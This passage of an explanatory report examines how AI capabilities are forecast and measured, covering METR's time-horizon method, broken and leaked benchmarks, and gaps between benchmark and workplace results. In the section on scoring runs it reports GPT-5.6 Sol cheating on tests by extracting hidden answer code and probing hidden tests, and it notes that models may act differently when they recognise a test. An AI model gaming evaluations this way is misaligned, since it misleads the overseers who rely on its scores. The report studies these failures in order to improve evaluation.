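Practice helped a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 rounds in a single setting and told them after every round when the switch had happened. In the last four rounds, 40 of 48 comparisons between settings still went in the direction that system neglect predicts. Students improved mainly where signals were precise. Part of the reason is that a reaction that would have been ideal in one round often did badly in the next, so accurate feedback could still mislead them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for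 trusting intuition are therefore harder to meet than they seem, because even fast, unambiguous feedback is not enough if it is inconsistent.

These results suggest that Clausewitz's advice to hold firm suits a commander whose reports are poor and whose situation rarely changes, because such people tend to overreact. It would hurt one with good reports in a situation that changes often, who is probably already too slow to react. AI forecasters have the further difficulty of having to estimate d and q themselves, that is, how noisy a benchmark is and how often the pace of progress changes. They have very few past changes on which to base the second estimate.

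### Reports that turn out to be false

A false report can keep influencing people after they learn it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did this less when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson.

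Corrections usually remove most of a false report's influence, but not all of it. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the correlation remaining after a correction was about 0.05. Corrections worked less well if the false report came from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if the correction came late.

News reports about AI often conflict, are partly false or arrive late. A laboratory's claim or a famous researcher's post may circulate for weeks before anyone checks it. The correction about Moltbook had the advantage of giving readers a replacement explanation, that people had directed much of what looked like autonomous behaviour.

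### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Intelligence analysts deal with false and conflicting reports as part of their job, but for a long time hardly anyone scored their forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) says that a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report urged US agencies to track the accuracy of the probabilities their analysts routinely but covertly produce. This recommendation was part of the background to the tournament in which the superforecasters emerged.

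The best available evidence comes from *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, and their probabilities explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Oskamp found the opposite error. Griffin and Tversky's theory offers one explanation for the underconfidence, since analysts often have a large body of evidence in which no single item is striking. Analysts may also be cautious because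 they have more to lose from a confident mistake than from a cautious forecast that turns out right. The study can't separate these explanations.

Mandel and Barnes then showed that a simple correction removed much of the underconfidence. If events to which analysts give a 75% chance happen 90% of the time, a reader can replace every 75% with 90%. The method needs a long record of scored forecasts, and it fails if the analysts' habits change.

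Clausewitz would probably not have expected such accuracy, but the Canadian analysts had time, colleagues and managers who reviewed their work, while his commander was in the middle of a battle. The analysts also chose many of their own questions, some of which were easy. Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with a mechanical rule given the same questions, so a high score doesn't show how much the analysts' judgement added.

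Even a direct comparison can be hard to interpret. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community was more accurate than its traditional reports. Most of the reports lacked numerical probabilities, so readers had to infer them from the text. Mandel (2019) replied that people should be somewhat sceptical, both that the market did better and that the wisdom of the crowd explained its advantage. He noted that this conclusion did not suit his earlier views, since he had criticised traditional analysis and recommended statistical alternatives.

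### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have mostly tried to improve analysts' judgement with written procedures. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it.

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst starts by listing all the plausible explanations and all the relevant evidence, including things she would have expected to see but hasn't. She makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She works across each row, marking whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation, and drops any evidence that fits them all. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Before reporting, she checks whether the conclusion depends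 on one or two items that could be mistaken or planted. In her report, she says how likely the other explanations still are and which future events would change her mind.

Suppose a new AI model scores twice as high as its predecessor on a public benchmark:

| Evidence | The model is more capable | The test questions leaked | The testers allowed more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public score doubled | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
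| The score on similar, unpublished questions hardly rose | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The testing records show the same number of attempts | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The doubled score prompted the discussion, but it doesn't help choose between the three explanations because all of them predict it. No evidence is inconsistent with a leak, so analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) ranks that explanation first. This conclusion would no longer hold if the unpublished questions were much harder, and the check for critical items should catch that.

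The method also discards information. Suppose a piece of evidence would appear 90% of the time under one explanation and 50% of the time under another. An analyst may mark it as consistent with both, although it favours the first by 1.8 to 1. Three independent items of this kind would favour the first by 1.8³, or about 5.8 to 1, but the table would show no difference between the explanations. ACH has no column for base rates either, although the successful training in the forecasting tournament taught people to start from them.

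Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts from the same cohort. Half had just learned the method and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common various characteristics were in it, so the experimenters could calculate the correct probabilities.

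Both groups did poorly. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's and more often broke the rules of probability.

Mandel and colleagues improved the answers much more by correcting them afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst gives the four tribes 40%, 40%, 30% and 10%, the total is 120%, and the nearest set that adds up to 100% is 35%, 35%, 25% and 5%, which is five points lower for each tribe. They then averaged the corrected answers of different analysts. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61%. Neither step required changing how the analysts thought or knowing the right answer.

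The experiment is small, and its analysts were new to ACH. It also gave them percentages, which real sources don't provide, so it suited arithmetic better than most intelligence work does. But other tests are not much more encouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel examined analysts' written work in 2019 and found that those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. They found mixed evidence that ACH reduced bias. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced the tendency to favour an early hypothesis only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis.

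A much shorter procedure has reduced overconfidence more. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to list reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one and stating their confidence. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In a second experiment, participants chose first and then wrote down a reason. Writing a reason against their answer helped, but writing one in favour made no difference, apparently because people think of supporting reasons without being asked.

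### When more information helps

More information helps most when the error is random. If a coin lands on its favoured side 60% of the time, the majority of five spins will match that side 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 spins about 98% of the time. A benchmark with more long tasks would narrow METR's intervals in the same way. But people tend to underweight large samples, so they would get the full benefit only by calculating what the sample implies.

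More reports can make a forecast worse when they repeat one source or add irrelevant detail, because they raise the forecaster's confidence without improving her accuracy. Adding more information also does little to correct the effect of a retracted report, unless it explains what really happened. A forecaster could instead record which reports she used for each estimate, and recalculate the affected estimates after a retraction. None of these experiments tested this method, but it addresses the problem directly because the new estimates are calculated without the false report.

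Written procedures have worked best on nearly mechanical tasks, such as making probabilities add up, averaging several people's answers or correcting a known bias. They also help when they make people write down a reason against their view. ACH requires more judgement at each step, and there is little evidence so far that it helps. For system neglect, the obvious remedy is to use a formula, like the one for the coloured balls or the standard one for a source that is sometimes wrong. The forecaster still has to supply the inputs, but she can write them down before the next result arrives, so that its size doesn't influence them.

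It is unclear how much of this applies to professionals. The students with the coloured balls knew the exact odds, nobody lied to them, and they couldn't consult a colleague or look for a better source. Working forecasters can do both, which may explain some of the Canadian analysts' success. But forecasters must also estimate how reliable their sources are, and the students neglected reliability even when it was shown on a screen. The British analysts were professionals, but their problem was as artificial as the students'. The Canadian analysts forecast real events, for which nobody can calculate the probability they should have given, only whether their forecasts were right on average.

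## How are AI capabilities measured, and how are the measurements checked?

A forecaster who reads that an AI system has a time horizon of five hours needs to know how testers arrived at that figure to judge how reliable it is. METR is a good organisation to follow through a whole assessment because it publishes its method, much of its data and its mistakes. Nearly every step involves a judgement that another competent tester could have made differently.

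### Choosing tasks and timing people

Measuring a time horizon starts with a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which reported the first time horizons, used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. A computer must be able to score each task, and the instructions must make sense to someone with no background in the project.

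METR's staff have no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and their choices affect the results. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the set to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors or an easy way to cheat. GPT-5's measured time horizon then rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. The estimated pace of progress since 2023 also increased, from one doubling every 165 days to one every 131.

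METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks, with the same instructions as the AI systems, and times them. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. METR (2026), a post by one of the measure's main authors, estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the task lengths by about 25%.

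METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people. On all but the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. When someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours, so ignoring failures makes tasks look shorter and understates what the models can do. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

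The measured length of a task can depend far more on who is timed than on how their times are averaged. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve some real problems from METR's own software. A problem that takes a contractor three hours might take a maintainer between 10 and 36 minutes. METR's times come from people who are new to the project, so a forecaster who reads them as maintainers' times will overstate a model's capability.

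METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March review of its statistical methods, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for single timed attempts. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The review's rough correction lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%.

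### Running the model

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. The harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The separation prevents them from tuning the harness to the tasks used for the measurement.

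Poor elicitation usually understates capability. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, where the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older history instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it also uses these settings in its products.

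ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, now reports results from two harnesses. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the OpenAI memory harness.

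Both scores are legitimate, but they suit different purposes. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing models. The score from the other harness is closer to what a customer can get from this particular model. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading, but many readers did so in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but the change of harness accounts for about 37 points of the apparent gap.

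Not every benchmark is as sensitive to the harness as ARC-AGI-3. When METR reran five models on its old tasks with a different harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Those changes are small compared with METR's margins of error. ARC-AGI-3 scores probably depend so heavily on the harness because a player has to remember what it learned many moves earlier.

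### Scoring the runs

METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a clear right answer, but for others, staff have to choose a passing score. For a group of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, they set it at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Cheating is harder to score. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. Staff use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs before METR decides how to score them.

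In June 2026, this decision determined almost the whole result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

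| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures understates its capability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. If they count as successes instead, the score overstates the model's software skill, because finding an answer key is a different task from writing the program. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

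METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used expert judgement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

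### Fitting the curve

From the scored runs, METR estimates how a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task. If t is the length and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β).

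Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons from December 2025, which The Decoder reported, were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope must be

β = ln 4 / (log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41.

METR's March review uses natural logarithms, with which the same slope comes out as 0.58.

With a slope of 0.41, doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by only a third. The odds fall from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) to even (50%) after 3.4 doublings, which make the task 10.7 times as long. The slope therefore accounts for the whole tenfold gap between the two horizons. On this curve, the model has about a 96% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

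The gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons shrinks as the slope of the curve relating success to task length gets steeper. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the models in the original study. At that slope, the two horizons differ by a factor of five, so a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 58 minutes instead of 27. At a slope of 0.25, they would differ by a factor of 47. Below that slope, METR regards the link between length and difficulty as too weak for a time horizon to mean much. It found a link this weak in tests of video understanding, where an hour-long video was not much harder than a two-minute one.

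A shallow slope can come from surprising failures on easy tasks. The fitting method heavily penalises a curve that predicts near-certain success when the model sometimes fails, so a few such failures flatten the curve. For a strong model, a flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The March review showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

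METR's fitting program also mistakenly included a term that pulled slopes towards zero, which flattened every curve slightly. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The December figures for Opus 4.5 came before the correction, so the error accounts for part of the tenfold gap.

The December results provide little evidence that Opus 4.5 was no better than older models on half-hour tasks. METR fits only two numbers for each model, h and β, and reads both horizons off the same curve. If a model does better on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the model's results on short tasks haven't changed. The March review also compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data by how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, which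 suggests that much of the difference between the models' individual slopes is noise.

### Publishing an interval

METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling. A program randomly draws task groups, tasks and runs from the existing ones, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.5, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January post states that its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With the larger task set, the estimate became 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, mostly because the number of long tasks had doubled.

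Resampling accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set, but not for errors in the task lengths, the choice of curve or decisions about cheating. In the March review, other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these results were still inside the published intervals, but only because the intervals were so wide. For GPT-5.6 Sol, treating cheating differently moved the estimate far outside the interval from METR's usual rule.

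Many of these errors affect all models alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than single figures. If the set contains unusually hard two-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too short, but the ratio between two models' horizons will change much less. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the rate of growth than in any one model's horizon. Comparisons are less reliable for the newest models, which are close to the upper end of the tasks, where there is little data and the estimates depend most on the shape of the curve. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

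### Broken questions and leaked answers

METR's problems are unusually visible because METR describes them. Popular benchmarks have had serious faults for years before anyone found them.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that it left out.

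These faults make scores too low as a measure of capability. They affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9% and had risen only six points in six months. The rise could have been small largely because the models had nearly run out of solvable problems, but a forecaster might have taken it for a slowdown in AI progress.

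The same benchmark also overstated capability because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. One of the models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did so when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

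These two errors do not reliably cancel, because their sizes depend on how good the model is. Suppose that 16% of a benchmark's tests reject every solution, and that an older and a newer model have both memorised the answers to another 10% of the problems. If the older model could solve 30% of such problems without memorised answers, the bad tests would lower its score by about 5 points and the leaked answers would raise it by 7, giving 32%. If the newer model could solve 90%, the bad tests would lower its score by 14 points and the leaked answers would raise it by only 1, giving about 77%. The benchmark would then show a gain of 44 points when the true gain was 60. If the newer model had memorised more answers than the older one, the measured gain would be larger.

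OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public problems to be broken. Human engineers put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

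Frontier models had already scored 80.3% on those 731 problems, which is higher than the share of problems that were sound. Even on the agents' lower count, a model with that score must have passed broken problems that make up nearly 8% of the benchmark. Lenient tests, which accept incomplete repairs, explain only part of this, because the agents found them in about 4% of the problems. The model must also have passed some problems whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading, and it may have done so by guessing well or knowing the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

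Expert checks missed many errors in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the answers and other experts checked them. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

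The errors in FrontierMath had mostly understated capability, since a wrong answer key marks a correct solution as wrong. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the models' ranking broadly the same. The experts' first estimate of the error rate was too low by a factor of about eight, if it counted the same kinds of error. The problems can take a specialist days, and a reviewer who cannot spend that long may have to trust the author's reasoning. Epoch AI was able to find suspicious answers by using AI models that could solve many of the problems.

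### What the checks can find

Testers have several ways to look for these errors. Each finds some errors that make models look too good and others that make them look too weak:

| Check | Errors that overstate capability | Errors that understate capability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rerun | A developer published its luckiest run or used an unusually favourable set-up | The harness lost the model's reasoning or its tools failed |
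| Held-out tasks | Answers leaked, or testers tuned the harness to the test | The public tasks were unusually hard for the model |
| Item audit | Tests accept incomplete work | Answer keys are wrong or tests too strict |
| Reading transcripts | The model cheated or recalled the answer | The model ran out of budget or hit a technical fault |
| Human baseline | Listed task times are too long | Listed times are too short, or no person can do the task |
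| Expert review of outputs | Work passes the tests but is poor | Good work fails the tests |

Independent reruns of a test normally use the same questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran all models on SWE-Bench Pro in the same set-up for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This removed differences between the companies' harnesses but left the benchmark's broken problems in. Outside testers can also be only partly independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

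Testing on held-out tasks, which developers have not seen, can reveal a gap in performance, but explaining the gap takes other evidence. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and for most models leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving them out cut the horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR thinks this drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter, because nearly all of it came from a handful of machine-learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 also does well on elsewhere. Such a drop can suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

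It also matters who has access to a benchmark's questions and solutions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI can use those 50 to check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously better on questions whose solutions the company can see. With so few questions, though, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

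An item audit finds the errors that the auditors look for. OpenAI chose the 138 problems it audited from SWE-bench Verified because a model had often failed them. This was an efficient way to find overly strict tests, but it would miss a lenient test that the model had passed every time. The engineers and AI agents who audited SWE-Bench Pro disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems and the agents in 4.1%.

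Transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run, can show how it reached an answer. In one SWE-bench problem, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software, which the model could have known only from its training data. Transcripts are less useful when a model copies an answer without comment, or when a developer does not share the model's private reasoning. OpenAI did give METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

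Human baselines show whether people can do a task, but the baseline score depends on whose attempts are included. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its games and reports that humans can solve every one. Its standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This excludes players who gave up, much as METR excludes failed attempts. Using the same kind of records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% would therefore exceed human performance by OpenAI's estimate but fall well short of it by ARC Prize's standard.

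Of these checks, only expert review of outputs directly assesses qualities that nobody has written into a test, such as whether a colleague could use the code. METR found that AI systems do substantially worse when people grade the whole result than when a program does, which matters a great deal for work outside the laboratory. Expert reviews are slow and expensive, and they have the same inconsistency problem that Goldberg found among clinicians. Testers can reduce it by having several experts grade each output separately and averaging their grades, a method that also helped the British intelligence analysts.

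## Why do benchmark scores and workplace results disagree?

Even a benchmark with no broken questions can be a poor guide to how AI systems perform at work. At OpenAI, Naam found a 33-fold gap between time horizons of about 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks and roughly nine hours on benchmarks. He puts the 80% time horizon at Google at 9 minutes, while the benchmark-based figure is 41 times as long, or roughly six hours.

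The nine-hour figure is an estimate. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is about four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For newer models, he estimated the horizon with a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If he had used the measured four hours instead, the gap at OpenAI would be 15-fold, which is smaller but still needs explaining.

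### What the companies measured

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and an update under the same title in November. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task on their own, had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a human would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The post counts everyone in OpenAI's research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

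The November update gives success rates for two groups of tasks in March and October. The last two rows of the table come from applying METR's curve to these rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
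| Calculated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculated 80% length for October matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck. His figure allows for flawed requests and faulty tools, while the rates in the table do not. The calculation also extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in either group. If agents had succeeded at 34% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 20 minutes.

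How fast agents seem to be improving depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On these figures, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend. The 80% length would take about a year and a half to double. Naam uses the 80% length, finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies, and concludes that the gap is widening. At 50% success, the gap would have widened much less.

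There is less evidence about Google. According to Naam, Google's chart covers only one period, so it gives no growth rate. He describes an adjustment only for OpenAI's figure, so the two companies' figures of 16 and 9 minutes can't be compared fairly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents are automating some parts of it. Google calls this a holistic assessment. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes such assessments as running various tests and then deciding how the results look, which makes Google's finding partly expert judgement.

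Google employees disagreed about how well a new Gemini model handled coding. According to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, people with direct access to the project said before its release that the model did well on benchmarks but struggled with some coding tasks when employees used it. Google disputed this, and another employee said that rigorous tests had found no such weakness on messy, real-world code. All of these employees were anonymous, so an outsider can't tell who was in the better position to know.

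### Clear instructions and open-ended work

The gap may arise partly because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can score the result. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues reported testing agents on work that has neither, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. They then gave agents these questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

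Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but this bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. The agents' automated reviews of their own work had already raised many of the same problems, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also broke explicit rules on paper length and exploration time, which a reviewer can check objectively.

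Agents can do very well at work that has a clear standard. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which scientists used agents to update old programs. One team rebuilt a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in the genome. The team could check the new version because it had the old one for comparison, and the two agreed more than 99.8% of the time on 10,000 test fragments. Across the eight projects, agents did well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. OpenAI and academic partners wrote the report on these projects, so the selection may favour successes.

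OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The table combines figures from the November update with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on that update.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
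| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do worst at writing software, even though a test can show whether the program runs, so clear standards can't be all that matters. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar pattern across broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. Clarity could still matter a great deal, because other differences between tasks may hide its effect. Monitoring tasks may be shorter on average than building tasks, and the classifier may overlook mistakes in a written answer more easily than a program that crashes.

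### Whose working hours?

METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to a project take, which can be 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, a three-hour task there might take METR's testers two working days or more. Adjusting for this difference in speed would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam accepts that the difference could be as large as tenfold, which would leave a gap of about threefold.

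This could be the largest single cause, but OpenAI's September post describes task length as the estimated time "a human" would take, without specifying how well that human knows the code. If the estimates assume a newcomer, they are already comparable with METR's and need no correction. METR's range also comes from only a few problems in one organisation's software.

### Requests that nobody could fulfil

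Some requests fail because they leave out the goal, ask for something impossible or depend on a broken tool. These failures shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. Agents must then complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall (0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94). With METR's average slope of 0.6, the impossible requests divide the 80% horizon by five but the 50% horizon by only 1.5. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate.

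Impossible requests are unlikely to explain the whole gap. On the same curve, a model with an 80% horizon of nine hours would complete about 91% of tasks that take 2.8 hours, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks in that group. Half of all requests would have to be impossible to account for that difference.

A much smaller share of impossible requests is enough to explain OpenAI's results if its staff are also faster than METR's testers. If they are ten times as fast, the benchmark curve predicts success on 59% of the shorter group of tasks and 44% of the longer one. If 22% of requests are also impossible, the predictions fall to 46% and 35%, the rates that OpenAI reported for October.

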